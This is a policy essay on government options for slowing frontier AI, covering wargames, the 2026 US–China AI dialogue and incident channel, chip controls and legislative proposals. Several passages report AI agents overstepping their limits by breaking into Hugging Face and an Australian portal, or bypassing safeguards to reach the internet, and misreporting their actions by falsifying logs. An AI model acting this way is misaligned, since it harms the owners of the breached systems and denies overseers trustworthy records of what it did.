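Nobody on RAND's simulated committee represents the Chinese government, so no player can offer the Americans a deal or break one. The game Intelligence Rising, which academics have been developing since 2019, has separate players for the rival governments and for technology companies. Axios reported in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that the players use cards and dice. A game typically has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a description by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

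The developers' main conclusions draw on 43 games over four years, or almost 200 hours of play. They found that technology firms generally end up racing each other, and that the firms stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. The facilitators noticed this pattern in games they had run themselves, so it is weaker evidence than a count by outside observers would be. It is still relevant to governments, because a government that relies on what companies tell it will tend to overestimate how careful they are. The European officials were in that position with FlowGPT.

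*Beyond human control* (2025) describes a session in Paris for 12 players, a mix of former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator reprimanded the players and announced that they had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. The game can show how people react to a growing risk of war, but it is not evidence that export controls would cause one, because the moderator supplied the link between the ban and an invasion.

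Individual players also matter a great deal. In one online game, an experienced player in the role of China spent heavily on secret moves from the start and built a powerful cyber advantage, even though the dice rolls for those moves were unfavorable in the first two rounds. A beginner might have played China very differently.

The AI Futures Project drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises when it developed *AI 2027*, so the results of its game are not independent of its written scenario. If today's players behave like the officials in the scenario, it may be because earlier players helped shape it, because today's players have read it, or both.

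After one of these games, a participant thought the Chinese side had been too cautious and might do better in another game by pressing for a deal early. An early deal would make sense for a country that expects to fall further behind, since it has more to offer before the gap widens.

In some versions of the game, the organisers write the desire for a deal into a role. In one version, US leaders are much more competent and much more worried about AI than players expect the real ones to be, and they lead an international agreement to pause. Another version gives these qualities to the Chinese government, which considers both the risk of extinction and American dominance in AI unacceptable. Such games are a good way to find out what a willing government could achieve, but not how it became willing. A count of races and deals across all the games would therefore be of little use unless the games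 were grouped by the goals the organisers gave each side.

### How much the exercises can prove

Smith and colleagues report that 17 of the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency were current or former government officials and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the 17 officials played in the fourth session, which had no analysts. In the third session, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts.

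Findings from all four sessions are more persuasive because the groups differed. For example, a group of officials and a group made up mostly of junior analysts both saw the need for a back channel to China. However, RAND looked for people whose work touched on AI or national security, or who had shown an interest in AI. A real cabinet will include members who have never thought much about AI, and some may be far less willing to believe that software has started a war by itself.

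Four sessions are also so few that all of them could recommend a measure that fewer than half of all possible groups would support. If only 47 per cent of groups would recommend it, four randomly chosen groups would still all do so about one time in 20 (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). RAND's sessions are weaker evidence than this calculation implies, because RAND didn't choose its groups at random and made small changes to the scenario and the options between sessions.

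*When the world's at stake*, an article in the defence and foreign policy publication War on the Rocks, argues that most wargames presented as analytical lack adequate statistics and control runs, and that designers can't easily measure players' biases. This criticism applies less to RAND, which doesn't claim to forecast what a government would do. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

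Crisis exercises may not predict how governments would behave, because players don't face the consequences that officials do. A player can recommend cooperation with China without risking a career, or recommend an attack without anyone dying. This could make players more conciliatory than a real government or more aggressive, and the exercises alone can't show which. Finding out would require comparing players' advice with what governments do in similar crises, and the AI incidents of 2026 provide some material for that comparison.

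## How did governments respond to the AI events of 2026?

In the summer of 2026, officials faced the kind of AI incidents that exercise designers had only imagined. These incidents were a mild test because they were warning shots, alarming events that fall short of catastrophe. A government that responds weakly to a warning shot might still respond strongly to a disaster.

### The summer's breaches

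In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's technical report.

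Congress took about eight weeks to respond. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. At the end of that month, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency, which handles competition and consumer protection, was investigating the leading AI companies. That investigation may not be a response to the breach, because Axios reported that it had started before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Such inquiries can uncover facts and lead to legislation, but they don't themselves change what a company may build or how it must test its agents.

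VOA reported that Australia had accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal, and OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government one. The Australian government can investigate a breach of its own systems, but it has much less say over how an American company trains and tests its models in the United States, where the breach began. The British government in *AI 2027* is in a similar position.

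The White House's main domestic response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court.

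The accord has the weakness that scenario scrutiny is meant to find. A company that falls behind has a reason to cut back on controls, and the only penalty for doing so is embarrassment. If the auditor is allowed to tell the government what it finds, it could still be a more reliable source of warnings than the leaked memo in *AI 2027*.

Binding rules exist mostly elsewhere, and legislators wrote them before the summer. According to the legal news service Mondaq, New York had finalised its RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI developers, by April, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union can bind companies that sell AI in its market, but the National Law Review reported that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amending law came into force on 27 July, 11 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but the EU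 had been preparing it for months, so the timing does not show how the EU judged the breach.

### From Beijing to Washington

Fudan University in Shanghai traces official talks on AI between the United States and China to a summit in San Francisco in November 2023. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Standard of Hong Kong noted that the Chinese foreign ministry was confirming an earlier announcement by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

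The first talks took place four months later, just before Xi's return visit to Washington. The Chinese commerce ministry said they were part of the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During that round, the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

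The officials who negotiate tariffs were therefore also negotiating about AI. This helps because they meet often and have their leaders' attention, but it also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

Trump and Xi met on 24 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported the White House's announcement that they had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" ("super intelligence") and had agreed to set up a channel for incidents, with the next exchange due by November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compared this with the Chinese foreign ministry's description of the agreement, which used almost the same words. The ministry wrote "AI" instead of "SI", although the White House claimed that both sides had agreed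 to use the new term.

The difference in wording would matter more in a treaty. If "super intelligence" covers every chatbot, a promise to limit it could mean almost anything, and negotiators who wanted to limit only systems far beyond human ability would need another term.

The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts told CBS News that working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

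Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, soon wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks had not covered sales of advanced chips and called them "the crown jewels of American technology", according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

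The dialogue is about as much international AI governance as Washington will accept, but Beijing presents it as one part of a larger system. When a reporter asked whether talks between two countries were a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should be the main channel. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quoted him as adding that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington.

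Bessent gave the fullest American account of the purpose of the US–China AI dialogue in a speech that Minh Phương's *Trung Quốc* (2026) dates to 10 November. He said the two countries were setting up a direct line so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted him as also expecting an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

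A shared approach to testing would be more ambitious than a hotline. Two governments that compare their tests learn what each considers dangerous, which they need to know before they can agree on a limit. However, Bessent described the shared approach as an expectation, and said the two countries would keep competing for the lead.

### An undefined incident

The agreement covers "incidents", but neither government has said publicly what counts as one. After the September summit, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times whether a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would staff each end of the line.

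Experts who spoke to VOA proposed different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and said both leaders should quickly be told of anything involving nuclear command systems.

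The choice of threshold makes a large practical difference. Under Triolo's test, a break-in like the one at the Australian portal would have required a call if the portal had been Chinese. Under Chan's, it might not have required one unless the breach did serious damage. A low threshold would give both governments practice using the channel but would also force companies to reveal embarrassing failures to a foreign rival. With a high threshold, officials might first speak to each other during a disaster.

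Even with a precise definition, a government would still depend on what its companies know. Suppose that agents escape from a test at an American laboratory and enter the computers of a Chinese power company. The laboratory would first have to notice what its agents had done. In July, OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to work out that its agents were probably responsible. If the laboratory took equally long, Chinese officials would go a week without an explanation from Washington for an intrusion from American machines.

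The laboratory then has to tell its government. Triolo said the United States and China would first need domestic systems that require the major companies to report serious incidents. Washington also needs someone to judge the report and a counterpart in Beijing to receive it. Greer said most governments have no department for AI, which makes it hard to know whom to call. Triolo suggested using technical staff who could work through existing AI safety institutes or new regulators.

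Finally, the Chinese officials have to believe what they hear over the hotline. The Straits Times reported that Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called a hotline "a step in the right direction" but said it was unclear how one government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive infrastructure in either country was not a deliberate attack. A state that had launched a real cyberattack could also use the hotline to call it an accident.

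Evidence such as logs of what the agents did, and on whose instructions, would help. But logs can reveal how a laboratory's best systems work, and Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how it protects sensitive information. The Hugging Face agents had also tried to falsify their logs, so a government could pass on false evidence without knowing it.

The channel still has some value. RAND's players wanted one like it, and in July there was no agreement to build one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship can support. If he is right, improving the channel is more realistic over the next year than negotiating a limit.

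### Chips, then Shenzhen

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* described the measures as interim rules. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that they also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Controls that apply only to shipments leave a large gap, because a Chinese laboratory can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting time in a data centre abroad.

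The most advanced chip China may still buy, under licence, is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. He said China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips, and guessed that it was many years behind.

The rules followed a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive had resigned. The scandal drew attention to the alleged smuggling of top-end chips to China. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, officials in Beijing believed that newly exposed divisions within the Trump administration had driven the rules. If the scandal did speed up the rules, the firmest American action of the autumn responded to a dispute over chips and spying and had little to do with AI agents escaping from their tests.

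Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. An obvious one was to resume China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, since the ban's suspension was due to expire later that month.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. The meeting lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xi said that the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. China's summary of the talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The White House had not published its own account when the first reports appeared.

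Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance. The headline calls this an agreement, which is too strong a word for a shared opinion that nobody had defined. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included that understanding.

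The new dialogue probably did not hold a proper session in November. The White House had promised an exchange by then, which The Korea Times took to mean the leaders' own meeting. The leaders did discuss AI, so by that standard Washington kept its word, but their hour in Shenzhen also had to cover farm exports, Iran and Taiwan. Greer had said in September that American and Chinese representatives would meet on AI within a month. The reports from Shenzhen in The Straits Times and by VOA do not mention a separate meeting of AI officials, an agreed definition of an incident, or anyone named to answer the line.

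### Why Washington and Beijing won't slow down

Trump's most frequent argument against slowing down is the race with China. After the September summit, he said the United States would not slow down because of its lead over China, according to CBS News. Business Today's *Trump Xi meet* reported that he considers American leadership in AI critical to economic and national power.

Trump also objects to regulation itself. VOA reported that in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and said he would not allow rules that destroyed the technology's potential. He called AI "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that need watching. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his warning that rules could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control.

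A negotiator could answer the first argument, about losing the lead, more easily than the second. A verifiable limit on both countries might preserve the lead, since both would stop roughly where they are. Chan even thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve talks with China. But someone who regards any international control of AI as illegitimate has no reason to prefer a well-designed treaty to a bad one. Chan considered a grand bargain or arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

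Chinese officials sound more cautious. Xi told Trump in September that AI should remain "always under human control" and that the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse, according to Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026). This statement does not call for a slowdown, since a government can believe it controls its AI while building more capable systems as fast as it can. ABP Live reported that both presidents had resisted calls from parts of the American technology industry to slow development.

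Beijing says that AI development and governance should advance together, within a fair system centred on the UN. On 13 November its foreign minister, Wang Yi, asked Washington for more cooperation on AI and complained that the idea of security was being stretched too far. Beijing may have a further reason for its position, not given in these statements. McGuire noted that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. A freeze at current levels would take that chance away, and the chip rules give Chinese leaders grounds to suspect that Washington wants to keep China behind.

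Other leaders asked for more at the UN General Assembly in September. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, describes the week. On the Monday, a UN-backed scientific panel warned, with the Hugging Face attack in mind, that existing safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, but Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

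Only Guterres's appeal was clearly about speed. The 22 countries asked for human control, which Xi also endorses and which Trump's Treasury Secretary has promised to discuss with China. The wording could attract wide support because it doesn't specify what anyone has to stop doing. The declaration's sponsors, Finland and Norway, also had less to lose than the governments they were addressing, since neither is home to a leading frontier developer.

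The US government has meanwhile tried to block new international institutions. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reported that a White House official said the US would press members of the G20, the group of major economies, not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. The group's summit is to take place near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026), so it had produced nothing on AI by early December. US priorities for the summit include lighter regulation and innovation in AI, according to *G20* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος.

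Trump and Xi were expected to meet there for the fourth time that year. On 4 December Trump said only that China would be represented "in some way", according to myportal.gr's *Τραμπ*, so it was unclear whether Xi himself would attend.

### What came quickly

The delays in the table run from the event in the second column, which did not always cause the act beside it.

| Act | Preceding event | Delay | Whom it binds |
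|---|---|---|---|
| Senate inquiry into OpenAI | Hugging Face discloses the attack, 16 July | About 8 weeks | Nobody, unless it leads to a law |
| White House accord | Hugging Face discloses the attack, 16 July | About 11 weeks | Nobody in law |
| First US–China talks on AI | May summit | About 4 months | Nobody |
| Working incident channel | September summit | Still undefined after 8 weeks | Nobody yet |
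| Chip rules of 16 November | Nvidia scandal | Probably short | Suppliers of advanced chips and computing power |
| US or Chinese limit on frontier AI | Appeals at the UN, September | None by early December | Nobody |

The United States imposed binding rules fastest when it could act alone, under existing powers, and against a rival. The Commerce Department could issue chip controls without negotiating with Beijing or waiting for Congress. American chip companies lose some sales under these controls, so the administration is willing to restrict its own industry for some purposes. This pattern matches the published scenarios. However, the evidence is only one set of rules, and the United States had years of practice with chip controls but had never built an AI incident channel.

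Talks came more slowly, and the incidents only partly explain them. Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have caused it. The incident channel came after the attack and deals with the same kind of accident, which makes it more plausible that the summer's breaches shaped the agenda. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise reacted in much the same way.

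The Democrats won control of Congress in November, which may strengthen this pattern before weakening it. One of their representatives, Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But William Yang of the International Crisis Group says the party's clearest signal on AI and China is that it will push for stricter export controls on chips. Those controls would slow Chinese developers without restricting American ones.

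## What decides whether a government acts in time?

To limit frontier AI, a government would need information, legal authority, time and will. The US Commerce Department had all four when it tightened its chip controls in November 2026. A frightening event can produce the will overnight, but passing laws and training inspectors takes longer.

### What officials can see

Officials learn most of what they know about a frontier model from the company that built it. In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and universities met in the US Capitol to discuss the risks of advanced AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), participants thought the US government lacked the capacity to respond to more autonomous systems. The options from the meeting included government testing of models, a trusted channel for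 information from developers, and a coordinating office modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

An executive order of June 2026 started work on a classified process for evaluating models, focused on cyber risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the process as voluntary, contested and incomplete, with several bodies competing to lead it. In China, at least eight bodies, including the army, have a stake in the subject, but none is clearly responsible for judging how dangerous a frontier model is.

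The July breach became public because the agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, argues that the public might otherwise never have found out. That is a guess, but Hugging Face did disclose the attack first. If a model deceived its testers and harmed nobody outside the laboratory, its developer might be the only one who knew.

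One remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the companies, with the kind of access employees have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) reports that the company has begun working with such evaluators. This helps a government only if the evaluators are allowed to tell it what they find and someone there understands the findings. Whistleblower protection is a cheaper safeguard, and *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, lists it among the immediate steps.

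### What the law allows

American presidents already have broad powers over industry, but Congress designed those powers mainly to supply the armed forces and deal with foreign threats. Export controls, for example, can slow a Chinese laboratory, but they do little to restrict an American company that trains a model in Texas for its own use.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows a president who has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad to block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A president might use the act against a foreign customer who rents American computing power, but it is poorly suited to dealing with an American model that has escaped from an American laboratory.

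The Defense Production Act of 1950 reaches further into the domestic economy. It lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, allocate scarce materials and demand information from companies. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the last of these powers to make developers report their largest training runs, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* relies on the same act to close five companies' projects. But the act is meant to increase production, which makes it an awkward basis for ordering a company to stop work, and a real company that received such an order would probably sue.

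Existing law therefore makes it easier for a president to speed up American AI, or to hold back Chinese AI, than to slow American AI down. A new law could change that. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), but any bill they pass will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI risk company Gladstone AI, told Shapira that this makes a treaty a "non-starter". A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but his successor can drop it more easily than a treaty. Chinese negotiators will remember that Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and that Trump left it in 2018.

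### Two years is six doublings

If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will double six times during a two-year negotiation, a 64-fold increase. METR's figure for February 2026 was 12 hours, or about a day and a half of human work. Diplomats who started talking because of a system with that ability would sign their agreement when systems could complete tasks of 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks.

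The answer depends heavily on how quickly task length doubles. In April, Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland estimated 4.5 months, down from the pair's previous estimate of 5.5, according to the AI Futures Project. Over two years, task length would grow about 40-fold at the new rate and 21-fold at the old one. The pace may also change during the talks. METR found that Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI now helps to develop them, Business Standard reported. A 64-fold increase in task length could easily make a limit drafted at the start of the talks obsolete by the end, although it wouldn't make a system 64 times as dangerous.

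Governments could easily take two years to act. The Asia Society expects the US–China process to take at least one to two years, and doesn't expect it to end in a single arms control treaty. Congress can take several years to act, as Amodei complained in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Anyone who hopes for a more willing president must wait until January 2029, about 25 months from December 2026. At a four-month doubling time, that wait also spans six doublings.

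Governments can save time by preparing before they are ready to decide. For example, Congress could let an agency update the technical thresholds as models improve, without having to pass a new law each time.

They can also start with domestic rules. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he regretted writing a scenario in which almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks that serious domestic rules would be easier to get and would make a deal more likely. According to 80,000 Hours, he tells people who fear losing the lead that Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so slowing the Americans would slow the Chinese too. The case for moving first depends on this claim, because if Chinese laboratories can advance on their own, the United States would give up some of its lead and might get nothing in return.

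### Would a warning shot bring action?

Many people expect little from governments today but think a bad enough scare would make them act. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* argues that shocks have often done more than years of abstract debate to move governments to control new technologies. It suggests that Mythos, an Anthropic model, may have helped put AI safety back on the U.S.-China agenda in May.

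The best-known case is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American and Soviet leaders struggled to exchange messages quickly while their forces stood ready for nuclear war. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19, so a treaty can sometimes be politically feasible.

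Chernobyl produced an even faster response. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident only after Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention that requires states to give early warning of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

In both cases, diplomats had already begun work. The three nuclear powers had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had issued voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents in 1985. Negotiators of an AI agreement have less earlier work to build on. Jeremie Harris expects a deadly incident to bring Trump and Xi together, but says the technology to confirm with confidence that China had stopped doesn't yet exist.

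The results were also modest. The test ban allowed underground tests, and both superpowers went on building warheads. The Chernobyl convention required states to report accidents but put no limit on reactors. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* points out that the hotline was useful for communication during crises, "not for producing arms control treaties". These cases are good evidence that an alarming AI event could lead to something like the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September, but much weaker evidence that one would lead to a halt. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress similarly thought the rogue AI incidents might have created an opening to discuss loss of control, but told readers not to expect a treaty.

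Other disasters led to less action. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat for over a decade. The treaty that bans biological weapons still has no inspection system. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet countries took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement. They left its rules on sharing dangerous pathogens for later talks, and the United States took no part.

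The number of deaths is therefore a poor predictor of how governments will respond. Chernobyl killed about 30 people in its first months, and governments agreed a convention within five months. It helped that the cause was clear and that diplomats had already half drafted a remedy that required little of governments. An AI disaster might have neither a clear cause nor such a remedy, especially if the evidence was in the logs of a company that feared prosecution.

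Alarm can also speed up an arms race. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. The Soviet Union expanded its nuclear forces rapidly in the years after the Cuban missile crisis, partly so that it would never have to back down again. Many American policymakers already see AI as a contest that one side must lose, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. They may see an AI that can black out a city as something the United States must have before China does.

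In the Harris brothers' extreme example of a sufficient shock, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* shows that in August 2025, users of the forecasting site gave a 78 per cent chance that the policy response would be insufficient even if AI killed more than a million people before 2050. "Insufficient" is vague, but the forecast is a reason not to rely on a disaster to prompt adequate action.

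### Voters and lobbyists

Most American voters support rules on AI, so they are not the main obstacle to them. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. In a Future of Life Institute poll published that October, 64 per cent said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

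The wording makes both majorities look firmer than they are. Gallup's question covered both AI safety and data security, so someone worried only about stolen bank details would have chosen the same answer as someone worried about extinction. The institute's 64 per cent combines people who want proof of safety with people who want a permanent ban. Both polls came before the breaches of summer 2026. Voters who prefer slower AI can still choose a candidate because of food prices.

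Companies care more, and they spend money to influence policy. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group on the other side. The industry is also split over China and open-source AI. Parekh notes that Amodei and Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang have disagreed about both all year.

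### The developers ask for rules

In the summer of 2026, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which said that governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this internationally. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed the letter. He found this encouraging because the companies' stated plan until then had been more or less to race.

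Amodei followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. According to Business Standard, OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

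On 30 November Amodei asked for a federal law. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) sets out his proposals:

- Companies would assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could block dangerous ones.
- Embedded evaluators would check that companies follow their own safety rules.
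- A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve its successors.
- Models above certain levels of capability would need matching safeguards before companies could train or deploy them.

OpenAI responded the same day with a proposal to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

Anthropic has also acted on its own. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. These steps are small, since task length grows by about a quarter in six weeks if it doubles every four months, and UA.News reports that smaller experiments continue during the delay. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

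The companies have a good reason to prefer a law to a promise. A developer that slows down alone loses customers and investors to those that don't, whereas a law slows all of them. But a company that was ahead and hoped to stay there would also want such a law.

### Whom would the rules serve?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape the rules to keep out competitors. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked, which gave critics another argument. One of the company's lobbyists promised to revise the draft, including on whether federal rules would override state ones. Amodei now says federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

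Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The November essay partly answers this objection by proposing that a public regulator have the power to block a model. The essay appeared 11 days after Anthropic's stock market listing, which raised $81.3 billion.

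The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, while the argument over AI is happening in public, before voters who distrust the industry. His point is fair for the essays but less so for the draft bill, which became public only because someone leaked it.

The charge of self-interest fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. A waiting period most hurts the company with the strongest model, which at the moment may well be his own. Audits and evaluators burden small companies more than rich ones, and export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. A rule that benefits Anthropic may still make AI safer. Congress could keep the waiting period and exempt small developers from some of the paperwork.

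Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and doubts that setting an example justifies joining the race. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence outright. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar wrote, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Because the people who want action disagree about what to ask for, a reluctant president can more easily do nothing.

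### The odds

Kokotajlo's team recommends Plan A, a verified deal between the United States and China to slow AI down. Plan D is to keep racing. In late July, team members gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance, according to 80,000 Hours. A week later, the host of the Lawfare podcast said that Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent after the Hugging Face attack and cut Plan D from 30 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the figures.

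Plan D therefore lost ten percentage points, while Plan A gained only three. The other seven must have gone to outcomes such as a brief American slowdown, an attempt to hold China back by force or sabotage, or a complete shutdown. On these numbers, the attack made Kokotajlo much less sure that governments would let the race continue, but only slightly more hopeful about the deal he wants.

Forecasting sites give similar odds for a treaty, though most of the available figures predate the summer's events. In July 2025, users answering Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave a 19 per cent chance that both countries would be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030, and a 30 per cent chance by 2035. A month later, the figures had fallen to 16 and 25 per cent. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors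 AI development* asked only whether both would sign one, and in January 2025 the forecast was 35 per cent by 2030. Signing is easier than ratifying, which may explain part of the gap, but only 19 people had answered the signing question.

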